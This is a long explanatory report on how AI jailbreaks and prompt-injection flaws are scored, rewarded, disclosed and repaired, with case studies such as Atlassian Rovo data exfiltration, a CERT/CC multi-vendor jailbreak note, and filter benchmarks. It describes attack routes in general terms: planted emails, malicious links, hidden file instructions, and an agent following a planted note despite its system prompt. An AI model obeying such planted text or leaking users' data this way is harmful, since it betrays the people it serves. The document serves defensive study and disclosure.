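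| Ease of obtaining it | No | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Quality of the output | Quality | Capability gain | Capability gain | No |

Because capability gain is relative to what else is available, a rating can go out of date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a common piece of software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Discoverability can also change. A technique scores 0 for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and publishing it raises that score even though the model behaves the same.

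The choice of baseline mattered a great deal in June 2026, when US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5. The government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls ended on 30 June and the model returned on 1 July. Anthropic called the finding a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that in Anthropic's tests several weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstrations. On Anthropic's later scale, that result would put the capability gain at or near zero. An official who considered only how dangerous the output was, even if it was available elsewhere, could reasonably have rated the jailbreak much higher.

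Comparing a jailbreak's output with existing sources keeps analysts from overrating information that any search engine returns, but they can easily set the baseline too high. The Center for Internet Security's *CIS Report Warns* (2026) describes tests in which three AI platforms gave detailed help with planning physical attacks. Much of the information was already public, but the models made it faster and easier to find and use, which matters most to people without expertise.

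A harder question is whether the baseline should include other jailbroken models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that a systematic search found a broadly effective jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost of finding one on those models above $14,200. Newer models still differ. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance of breaking the chemical-weapons safeguards in one attempt as 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November 2026.

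If an attacker can get the same help from Grok for $58, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds little, so one company's weak safeguards lower the severity of every other company's failures. The Forum's framework appears to work this way, since Tom's Hardware lists models with fewer safeguards among the alternatives that can reduce a rating to zero. This is a defensible way to decide what to fix first, but a poor reason to leave a jailbreak open, because every developer could point to another developer's model.

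### What the bounties pay for

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of requests. The jailbreak has to get past the classifiers that block dangerous requests and replies, and extract answers to a set of harmful biological questions that only accepted participants see. Anthropic sets the payment on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric to rate how detailed and accurate the answers are.

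In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Its programme, which also concerns biology, covered both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 until 27 July, when testing of GPT-5.5 was due to end. OpenAI plans to extend it to later models. OpenAI's most precise published criterion is in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which required one prompt that got the model to answer all five test questions from a new chat without triggering moderation.

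An older set of terms, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), offered more money for a single prompt that worked on every question. The first person to get the model to answer all ten questions with one prompt would earn $25,000, and the first team to do it with several prompts would earn $10,000. Both would have shown OpenAI ten dangerous answers, so it valued the reusable prompt at an extra $15,000.

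"Universal" has no agreed meaning, though. FAR.AI applies the word to an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. A prompt that got answers to four of five questions would pass that test, but OpenAI would treat it as a partial win and might pay a smaller award. The Forum gives its top rating for scope only to a jailbreak that works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign.

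Developers also grade these findings themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that the rubrics are often secret, that one developer's top-severity finding may hardly interest another, and that developers gain from understating severity. Both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, but the incentive they describe is real. Whether something counts as a jailbreak can also depend on its severity. When a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the posts didn't demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true one would have to bypass core safeguards and give meaningful assistance.

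Anthropic does publish its criteria for cyber jailbreaks, although its reporting channel for them pays nothing. Resilient Cyber would prefer an outside body such as OWASP to own the scale, for the same reason that people distrust software vendors who score their own vulnerabilities. (The article's author is a founding member of OWASP's AIVSS project.)

### Insults on every model, or a serious crime on one

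Take two hypothetical jailbreaks. One makes every tested model write insults and does nothing else. The other gets a single model to give detailed, accurate help with a serious crime. Suppose the tests cover five vendors and ten models, neither technique works on a second subject, and both have an output quality of 90%. 0din's formula gives:

| Term | Insults on every model | Serious crime on one model |
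|---|---|---|
| Vendors (0.25 × V) | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Models (0.15 × M) | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Subjects (0.3 × T) | 0 | 0 |
| Quality (0.3 × Q) | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Score out of 10 | 6.7 | 3.35 |

The insults score exactly twice as high as the second jailbreak. Even if that jailbreak worked on every subject, which would add 3 points, it would reach only 6.35. 0din itself would probably not pay for the insults, since none of its five tests covers them, but a company that used the formula to rank its own queue would still place the insults higher.

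Adding a term for harm doesn't necessarily reverse it. Let w be the weight on harm, and let breadth have the rest:

score = 10 × (w × harm + (1 − w) × breadth)

The insults could be rated 0.1 for harm and 1 for breadth, and the serious crime 0.9 for harm and 0.1 for breadth.

| Weight on harm | Insults on every model | Serious crime on one model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.75 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.0 |
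| 75% | 3.25 | 7.0 |

At equal weights the insults come first, which few people would defend, and the order changes when harm has about 53% of the weight. Part of the problem is the harm scale, on which help with a serious crime is only nine times as bad as an insult. Multiplying harm by breadth still puts the insults first, with 0.10 against 0.09 for the crime. If the crime is really a thousand times as harmful, multiplying harm by the number of models gives 10 for the insults and 1,000 for the crime.

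The Anthropic and Forum scales cover only cyberattacks, but their rule about capability gain would be enough to rate this case without any weights. Anyone can write an insult without help, so the jailbreak adds no capability, however many models it affects.

If the aim is to measure harm, the number of models a jailbreak works on should carry less weight than 0din gives it, because an attacker needs only one. That number is a better guide to how many developers have to respond and whether attackers can switch to another model after the first fix.

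### Safety finding or security finding?

Barlow argues for rating security and safety findings separately. Security findings, in which an attacker reaches data or misuses a tool, can keep their CVSS scores. For safety findings, each customer should define its own worst outcomes, because hateful text in the marketing for a children's book does far more damage than the same text on an internal page. Barlow would also pay researchers for how severe and repeatable the outcome is, not for how clever the technique is. Barlow's employer, the bounty platform Intigriti, builds tables of these outcomes for its customers, but the children's book example is fair, and CVSS doesn't capture the difference in damage.

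Large developers also handle jailbreaks separately from security vulnerabilities. OpenAI runs separate safety and security bounties and doesn't assign CVE IDs to jailbreaks, while Microsoft sends findings that affect only a model's text to a separate content process. Assessing the two also takes different skills. A security engineer can trace how a request reached a database but usually can't tell whether an answer about a pathogen is correct.

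The case for putting jailbreaks through security triage starts with AI agents. Resilient Cyber says the same jailbreak poses a categorically different risk in a customer-service chatbot than in a model that can act on a company's live systems without supervision. A jailbreak that works in chat can also be extended quickly to agents. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak of Fable 5 that worked for single replies within hours and extended it to agentic tasks within days.

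Harmful text can also be a security problem for somebody else. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, stresses that a jailbreak gives an attacker whatever abilities the model has. If the model is good at writing exploits, the harm will fall on other companies' systems, even though the model's own product remains secure.

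Suppose a user finds a technique that makes a shop's chatbot write insults, and the shop classifies the report as a content issue. The chatbot can also look up orders, and the same technique later makes it show the user other customers' purchases. If the user can read any customer's orders, the CVSS 3.1 score rises from 0 to 7.5, using the metric values NVD chose for EchoLeak. The score would have stayed at 0 if the order system itself had checked the customer's login.

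The shop needed someone who knew about the order tool to see the first report and try the technique on that tool. Neither side needs the insults to have a CVSS score. A content team can still judge how bad the text is, as long as a security engineer also checks what else the same model can reach.

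## Who should be told about the flaw, and when?

The user who made the shop's chatbot write insults told the shop, so the report at least reached the company that had connected the order tool. If the user had told only the model's developer, nobody who knew about the tool would have seen the report. If the user had posted the technique on social media, strangers could have tried it on customers' orders before the shop heard of it.

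The usual way to avoid both problems is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds the flaw tells the vendor first and the public later. Ordinary software normally has one vendor to tell, and its patch protects everyone who installs it. An AI flaw may involve several companies, none of which can remove it completely, and an attacker may need only the text that demonstrates it.

### Reporting the calendar attack

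Suppose a researcher with a test account discovers that a planted email can make the accountancy firm's assistant put client data in a calendar event and invite a stranger to it. Four organisations could do something about the flaw.

| Who | What they could do |
|---|---|
| The assistant's supplier | Require approval for events with outside guests, and tell customers |
| The model's developer | Make the model less likely to obey such emails, and warn other companies that use it |
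| The company hosting the mailboxes and calendars | Restrict invitations to outsiders, and search its logs for earlier attacks |
| A coordinator such as CERT/CC | Reach suppliers of similar assistants whom the researcher doesn't know |

The supplier should be told first, because it can close the calendar path for every customer without waiting for anyone else. The model's developer should be told at the same time if the email also works on the model outside this product, since the supplier is unlikely to know who else uses the model. If the model's weights are public, nobody can update all the copies, but the site that distributes the weights could put a warning on the model's page.

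The recipients need enough detail to repeat the attack and work out how far it reaches. *Report A Vulnerability*, the reporting policy of the workplace software company Atlassian, asks for the type of issue, the product and version (or the web address of a cloud service), the potential impact, and the steps and any code needed to reproduce it. For the calendar attack, the researcher should add the model version if known, the assistant's settings, where the planted text entered, and a log of what the assistant did.

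The researcher should also give the number of attempts and successes, so that an engineer who sees a few tries fail doesn't close the report. Made-up client data is safer than real data in the demonstration, and it avoids a problem at companies like Atlassian, which refuses requests to publish reports that contain customers' data.

No single waiting period suits all the recipients. The supplier might turn off outside invitations within a day, while the model's developer might need months to train a new release, which might still obey some planted emails. The researcher could reasonably publish once the supplier has closed the calendar path and customers have had time to check for past thefts. The publication should name the product, the path, the affected dates and any settings that customers should change. The email's exact wording can stay private while similar wording still works on other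 assistants.

### Vendors that nobody can reach

This procedure assumes that every company has a channel for receiving reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, checked 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They found no such channel at 96 companies (36%), not even a security email address. About 40% of the companies paid for reports, 16% accepted them under a published policy without paying, and the rest offered only a contact address.

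Only 8% of companies that provide models had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of those selling data science and machine learning platforms. A researcher may therefore find it easier to reach the model's developer than the company whose product is open to attack. Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either forward relevant reports to their model's developer or disclose which AI services they depend on, so that researchers can contact the developer directly.

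48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies, but a company that didn't mention them may still accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, didn't mention them in its policy but had patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code. Seven companies refused reports of AI vulnerabilities outright.

The paper's most quotable figures are the shares of policies that accept each type of flaw. They come from very small numbers.

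| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but one acceptance out of seven is 14%. The error may have come from dividing the one acceptance by the six exclusions. The rate for prompt injection would move by seven percentage points if a single company changed its mind.

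More importantly, the percentages are based only on policies that address the type of flaw in question. Of all 264 companies, ten (less than 4%) have policies that accept reports of prompt injection, and three (about 1%) have policies that accept reports of jailbreaks. The 71% fairly describes how companies treat prompt injection when their policies mention it, but not the chance that a randomly chosen AI company would accept a report.

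Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact as a reason for excluding AI flaws, seven said the behaviour was expected, five said it couldn't be reproduced reliably, and two said it couldn't be patched. The lack of a patch is a fair reason not to pay a reward, since a bounty programme exists to get things fixed, but it is a poor reason to reject the report, because a developer that can't fix a flaw can still warn the companies building on its model. Eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, dealt with this by offering a separate, unpaid reporting channel.

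The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and more than fifteen companies had changed theirs that year, so companies will have dropped some of the exclusions since then. OpenAI, for example, now pays for universal jailbreaks in biology.

### Two jailbreaks on eight services

A coordinator can help when one technique works on many companies' models. In early 2025, David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle each reported a jailbreak that worked on several chatbots with almost no change in wording. The CERT Coordination Center handled both reports and described the jailbreaks in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). The first jailbreak affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, and the second affected seven of those eight.

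CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, which gave the first group 50 days and X 17. Any single publication date is unfair in this way when a coordinator discovers affected companies one at a time. Waiting longer for X would have left users of the other services uninformed for longer.

CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own, but considered the risk higher because they worked on so many services. In its note, it explained each technique in general terms and printed no prompt. The note has a public number, VU#667211, and a separate entry for each jailbreak. Suppliers could cite that number when telling customers whether their products were affected, which is useful because this kind of flaw rarely receives a CVE ID.

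Customers would have learned much less about the repairs. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services, but the vendor list contains only one statement, from DeepSeek, and gives the status of the other six vendors as "unknown". A company that had built a product on a model from one of those six couldn't tell from the note whether the vendor had changed anything.

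DeepSeek's own entry is confusing too, because it gives the status for the first jailbreak as "not affected", although the same note includes DeepSeek among the affected services. In its statement, DeepSeek explained that the supposedly internal details in the example were hallucinations, and that it considered this a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". "Not affected" therefore seems to mean that DeepSeek didn't count the result as a vulnerability, but a supplier who read only the status could easily think, wrongly, that the jailbreak had failed.

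The CERT Coordination Center had an easier task in January 2025, when it published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*. That jailbreak concerned one service, so there was one developer to notify.

### A standard report and legal protection

Kuzsmar and Liddle had a coordinator to contact the vendors for them, but many researchers tell only one developer, or nobody. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed three remedies: a standard report for AI flaws, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection for researchers, and better infrastructure for distributing reports to everyone affected.

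In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel describe a standard report that would identify the system and the time of the test, explain the flaw and how to reproduce it, list the policies it violates, and include tags to help with prioritising. For flaws in a model's output, they recommend also reporting how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. A developer could then tell a one-off oddity from a flaw that appears in a quarter of attempts.

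A proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would send reports to the relevant companies, which could include model developers, application makers, hosting services and sites that distribute models. It would also set the period before publication and handle requests to extend it. This would only partly help with the problem of the 50 and 17 days, because an outsider often can't see which products contain a model.

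Legal protection matters because a company's terms of use may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Running the calendar attack 50 times with a script might break such a rule. Under a safe harbour, the company promises not to take legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke its testing rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI, but only 18% of the others.

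Atlassian's clause treats research that follows its policy as authorised under US computer-crime law and waives any conflicting terms of use. But such a promise binds only the company that makes it. A researcher who tests the email assistant may also send attacks through servers run by the model developer and the mailbox host, and would then need protection from both of them as well as from the assistant's maker.

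### What reporting forms leave out

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build the shared report. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security coordinators and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, but most asked only for the model's name or left further details to a free-text box. Developers told the researchers they also need the version, the location and the access channel, meaning how the person reached the model. Someone can use Claude on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface or inside another company's coding tool. Each route may have different instructions, filters and permissions. If a report gives only the name "Claude", the recipient can't tell whether the flaw affects all of these routes or comes from the coding tool's own software.

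Only two forms, CERT/CC's and Google's, asked whether the flaw was already public. Recipients need to know this early, because it determines whether they have weeks to prepare a response or no time at all. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who wants to tell every company that may be affected usually has to fill in a separate form for each one.

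With FLARE-AI, the researcher fills in one form with 6 required fields and up to 30 in total, then chooses which developers, coordinators and databases should receive it. The software produces a file that the recipients' systems can read automatically, and keeps no copy by default. The form starts with questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the software directs the researcher to the appropriate authorities, since merely possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime.

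Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had already found, and Longpre and colleagues fixed problems such as unclear terms. We don't yet know whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. Sending a report to dozens of recipients makes it more likely to leak, so a researcher might do better to send the attack text only to the companies that have to reproduce the attack.

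### Two flaws in Atlassian's assistant

A well-run reporting channel doesn't guarantee a quick answer. Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, can search a company's Jira tasks, Confluence documents and data in other connected services. Two security companies found different ways to make it send such data to an outsider, and had very different experiences when they reported the flaws.

Varonis found the first, which it named RovoBlast. An attacker could put instructions in a link to Rovo. If a logged-in employee clicked the link, Rovo treated the instructions as the employee's request, found data that the employee could read and sent it to the attacker's server. *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, a report of the flaw by someone using the name loacker, demonstrated the theft of a private API key.

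loacker reported RovoBlast through the bounty platform Bugcrowd on 4 November 2025. It was 6 January 2026 before the report had a rating, P2, the second-highest on Bugcrowd's scale, and a reward of $6,000. Atlassian fixed the flaw on its own servers on 8 July, 246 days after the report, and loacker confirmed that the fix worked. The record became public after that.

Customers had no patch to install, and The Hacker News (2026) found no CVE ID for the flaw as of 8 August. This is common for hosted services, as OpenAI's policy on CVE IDs illustrated. A security team that relies on CVE records for warnings would not have heard about RovoBlast. Even without a patch, a company might want to search its logs for suspicious links or replace any keys stored in Confluence, because Rovo had been vulnerable for at least eight months.

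PromptArmor found the second flaw. In *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, it showed that instructions hidden in an uploaded file could make Rovo add Jira and Confluence data to a web address and open it. The attack worked even when a company had switched off web search for Rovo, because that setting didn't stop Rovo from opening web addresses.

PromptArmor reported this flaw to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and received a case number two days later. It wrote again on 4 June and 29 July, says it heard nothing more, and published on 5 August with the flaw still open. Under its policy, Atlassian accepts requests to publish only after a fix is in place, so PromptArmor would have had to wait for as long as the fix took. Piao and colleagues had classed Atlassian among the nine vendors most supportive of AI reports, so the lack of a policy does not explain its silence.

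| Flaw | First report | Time before publication | State at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two jailbreaks | 6 March 2025 | 50 days | Some services altered |
| Rovo, uploaded file | 23 May 2026 | 74 days | Not fixed |
| Rovo, link (RovoBlast) | 4 November 2025 | At least 246 days | Fixed |

PromptArmor's decision gave customers useful information. An administrator who had turned off web search to keep data inside the company now knew that this wasn't enough. The Hacker News pointed out that administrators could block Rovo in particular apps and tighten its permissions. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) gave similar advice, such as disconnecting services that Rovo doesn't need and keeping legal and financial documents out of its reach. These measures reduce the damage from both attacks and from unreported ones.

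The public Bugcrowd record of RovoBlast includes the full text of a working attack. With ordinary software, publishing an exploit is fairly safe once every customer has the fix. The RovoBlast fix stopped links from delivering the text, but an attacker could try the same wording in an uploaded file or on another company's assistant. The Hacker News couldn't establish whether the July fix had also affected PromptArmor's route.

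### Publishing when no full fix exists

People who favour early publication argue that attackers may already know about the flaw and that customers can't protect themselves from something they haven't heard of. Publication also pressures a vendor that has stopped replying. People who favour silence argue that an attack written in ordinary language takes no skill to copy. If no patch is coming, publication may help attackers for years, and the same text may work on models whose developers received no warning.

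Much of this disagreement is about two quantities. Let s be the share of exposed customers who protect themselves after reading about the flaw, and let k be the factor by which publication multiplies the risk to each of the others. Publication reduces the expected number of breaches if

k × (1 − s) < 1

Suppose 1,000 companies use an assistant, and attackers would breach 1% of them, or 10 companies, each month if the flaw stayed secret. Publication doubles the risk for companies that do nothing, but 60% switch off the risky function. Attackers then breach 2% of the remaining 400, or 8 companies. If only 30% had switched it off, attackers would have breached 14. When publication doubles the risk, it reduces breaches only if more than half the companies act. When it makes attacks ten times as likely, more than 90% have to act.

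The calendar attack is a good candidate for publication if customers can block outside guests with one setting. RovoBlast was a weaker candidate at first, because restricting an assistant's access takes work and a server-side fix would protect everyone at once. That argument against publishing weakened as the months passed. If attackers are already using a flaw widely, k is close to 1, and publication is worthwhile even if few customers respond.

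For a jailbreak that helps with a serious crime, s is close to zero because the people in danger are strangers who can't protect themselves by changing a setting. Publishing the prompt would therefore mostly help criminals. A general description like CERT/CC's can still be justified if it leads other developers to test their models.

This calculation also favours leaving out the attack text in most cases. Customers rarely need the text to protect themselves, so publishing it raises k while hardly changing s. The main drawback is that outsiders can't check a claim they can't reproduce, and a vendor could dismiss it. To address this, the researcher can give the text to a coordinator or an independent tester and publish the success rate and test conditions. Withholding the text won't stop a skilled attacker, who can write new text once the route is known, but it will slow down the much larger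 number of people who can only copy an existing attack.

The formula leaves out the vendor's response. Always waiting for a fix before disclosing gives the vendor little reason to hurry, and if the flaw has no full fix, it means permanent secrecy. It makes more sense to agree on a disclosure date in the first message and extend it only if the vendor can show progress. The date should depend on when customers can have a reasonable mitigation rather than a complete fix.

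### What the law requires

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guide, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must then send a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. The reports go to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

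The manufacturer must also inform affected users and tell them about any steps they can take. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that a customer's complaint or a media report can start the time limit running, because it runs from when the manufacturer learns of the exploitation.

A researcher's discovery does not normally trigger these duties. A vulnerability is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. According to a compliance guide from Sorena, the Commission has confirmed that flaws found in good-faith testing or through a bug bounty do not have to be reported without such evidence. Neither Rovo disclosure contained evidence of malicious use.

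Many AI products also fall outside the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) because they are hosted services. The Act covers remote processing only if a product's manufacturer designed it or had it designed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) that, under the Commission's guidance, the Act applies only if the user receives software to operate, for instance by downloading it. Software that runs remotely for users therefore often falls outside the Act.

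| Product | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Assistant that users install, with servers run by the same manufacturer | Yes, including the servers it needs |
| Assistant that people use only through a browser | Usually not |
| Another company's hosted model that an installed assistant calls | Probably not, though the assistant itself is covered |

A developer could therefore have a reporting duty for an email assistant offered as an installed app, but not for the same assistant offered as a website. However, medium-sized and large cloud providers come under a separate EU directive on network security, which has its own rules for reporting incidents.

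The Act also lets anyone voluntarily report a vulnerability in a covered product to a national response team or ENISA, which must keep the information confidential. This could help researchers when a vendor is one of the 36% with no reporting channel. If the flaw has no fix or mitigation, the reporting platform must share the details only with those who need to know. The Act is weaker on legal protection, because it only encourages EU countries to adopt guidelines against prosecuting security researchers.

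The EU's AI Act has separate rules for serious incidents, which include deaths and serious damage to health or property. A flaw that has not yet caused harm is not a serious incident. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, have a similar duty. In April 2026 the Commission stated that the rules for general-purpose models already applied and that other parts of the Act would start on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. It had also proposed amendments, so providers of high-risk systems need to check which date now applies to their duty.

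If an attacker used the calendar to steal clients' tax records, EU data protection law would normally require the accountancy firm to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about the theft. The firm would have this duty even if the assistant ran only in a browser and its supplier had nothing to report under the Cyber Resilience Act.

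## What does it take to fix the flaw, and how is the fix checked?

Once a theft has been reported, somebody still has to change the assistant, the model or the firm's settings so that the next planted email fails, and then check whether the change worked. With ordinary software, checking is fairly simple because the new version either contains the faulty code or doesn't. But vendors of AI assistants have several times blocked one way of stealing data, and researchers have then got data out by a slightly different route.

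### Patching, remediation and mitigation

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between patching, remediation and mitigation, terms that people often use interchangeably. Patching removes the vulnerability from the product. Remediation includes patching but also covers shutting the system down. Mitigation leaves the vulnerability in place. The paper came out of a workshop in July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT.

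Musser and colleagues found it hard to define a patch for a model. Most people use the term to mean retraining the model until the vulnerability is gone, but researchers had already shown that meeting some formal definitions of such a patch didn't guarantee removal. Retraining could also be very expensive, make the model worse at ordinary work, or introduce new vulnerabilities. Musser and colleagues therefore expected developers to leave systems with known vulnerabilities online and rely on mitigation.

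That has proved right for prompt injection, but two things have changed. Leading developers now release new models several times a year and routinely train them against prompt injection, so one flaw no longer requires a whole retraining of its own. And much of the danger now comes from an agent's tools, which ordinary software controls. If the supplier of the accountancy firm's assistant makes its software refuse all outside guests, it has patched the calendar path in the old sense. The model will still follow instructions in planted emails as often as before, so the change only mitigates the underlying flaw.

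The supplier, the model's developer and the firm can make seven kinds of repair between them. The speeds in the table are rough estimates for a hosted product.

| Repair | Speed | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Training and side effects | Any text that the new model still obeys |
| Filter input or output | Days to weeks | False alarms | Attacks that read like ordinary text |
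| Change the developer's instructions | Hours | Very little | Cases in which the model ignores them |
| Close the way out | Days to weeks | Some links and images stop working | Other ways out, and harm inside the account |
| Cut permissions | Days | Some tasks fail | Misuse of the remaining permissions |
| Require approval | Days | Interruptions | Approval by people who don't read the request |
| Withdraw the feature | Hours | The feature | The same flaw in other features |

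### Retraining the model

Developers train a model against prompt injection by showing it many planted instructions and rewarding it for continuing the user's task. Unlike a change to one application, the new model protects every product that adopts it, however the planted instructions reach the model.

Attack success rates have recently fallen sharply. On a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, The Decoder reports a success rate of 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are typical, the same attacker could probably break fewer than about 2.3% of similar ones (at a 2.3% success rate, the chance of no successes in 129 scenarios would be 0.977^129, or about 5%). However, Opus 5 still receives instructions and untrusted text in a single sequence, so its developer can lower the success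 rate but can never declare the flaw gone.

A new release can also bring back problems unrelated to the repair. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic notes that the model had become more willing to comment on users' health from photographs of their bodies. A developer who upgrades for better resistance to planted emails also gets the rest of the new model's behaviour.

### Filters and false alarms

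A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that reads text on its way into or out of the main model and blocks whatever looks dangerous. A supplier can add one without changing the main model. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences, including filters, on agents built on five models. They first used a fixed attack from the AgentDojo test suite, then had another language model rewrite attacks over six rounds. After each round, that model received only the attack's success rate.

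| Filter, protecting GPT-4o-mini | Fixed attack | Rewritten attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |

A supplier who had tested PIGuard only against the fixed attack would have thought the problem was solved. But GPT-4o-mini is an old model and rather easy to attack. With Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the same filter, the rewritten attacks succeeded only 4.6% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the fixed attack 99.7% of the time with no filter, so almost any filter tested with it would have looked excellent.

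The user's request also mattered. PIGuard let through 17.3% of rewritten attacks when the user had spelled out exactly what to do, but 54.2% when the agent's actions depended on the material it read, as when the user asked it to do everything on a to-do list. An attacker can then add the harmful action as another item on the list, where it doesn't look like an attack.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes the same point about real attacks, which increasingly resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people. One email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 looked like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring, and it worked in half the tests. OpenAI says filters don't usually catch such attacks, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

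A filter can also be poorly suited to the attack it is meant to stop. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) put filters based on Llama Guard in front of two models and attacked them through tool descriptions that presented a harmful action as a normal setup step. The filter reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-4o by only 15.3%, and on a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro the rate went up. The paper suggests that the filter's instructions may have interfered with Gemini's tendency to refuse.

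Filters also block material by mistake. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by between a quarter and a half on every model tested, because they removed material the agents needed. Jailbreak filters, which check what users type, do much better. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) measured false-alarm rates on harmless requests of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard, 1.6% for its own filter and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool. These figures mean little without the matching detection rates, since a filter that never blocked anything would score 0%.

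Even a low false-alarm rate can produce more alarms than people can handle. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1.6% of harmless emails. For every 10,000 emails, the accountancy firm would get about 160 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, and employees would soon learn to dismiss them all.

A filter for a web-browsing agent may check every step. *WARD* (2026) tested several filters on pages assumed to be harmless. Two versions of the WebAgentGuard filter raised false alarms on about 5% to 14% of steps, while the paper's own filter did so on about 0.2%. With a Claude model as the agent, the 802 tasks took 7,344 steps, or about nine each. At the larger WebAgentGuard's rate of 11.6%, randomly distributed alarms would have interrupted about two thirds of the tasks. Measured performance fell by only about 10%, so the alarms probably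 clustered in a few tasks, or the agent often continued despite them.

### Changing the developer's instructions

The easiest fix is to add a sentence to the system prompt. According to Anthropic's card, the default system prompt on claude.ai, the company's own chat site, reduced the new model's comments on users' bodies. Companies that use the model through Anthropic's programming interface don't get that prompt and would have to write a similar one themselves. In an earlier card, Anthropic likewise reports that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the interface without a system prompt.

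But a model can ignore such a sentence, as some did with the patched skills. The security company Reco planted a false routing note in a customer record that a sales agent running on Claude Fable would read. The system prompt told the model to treat records as passive data and never to follow instructions in them. The model followed the note anyway and looked up another company's deals. The instruction therefore wasn't a dependable control, though one transcript from a company that sells protection isn't enough to establish how often this happens.

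### Limiting what the agent can do

OpenAI recommends designing an agent on the assumption that somebody will eventually fool it. The company compares the agent to a customer-service employee who can give refunds. The employer knows that some customers will lie, so ordinary software caps the refunds, which limits how much money a successful lie can lose.

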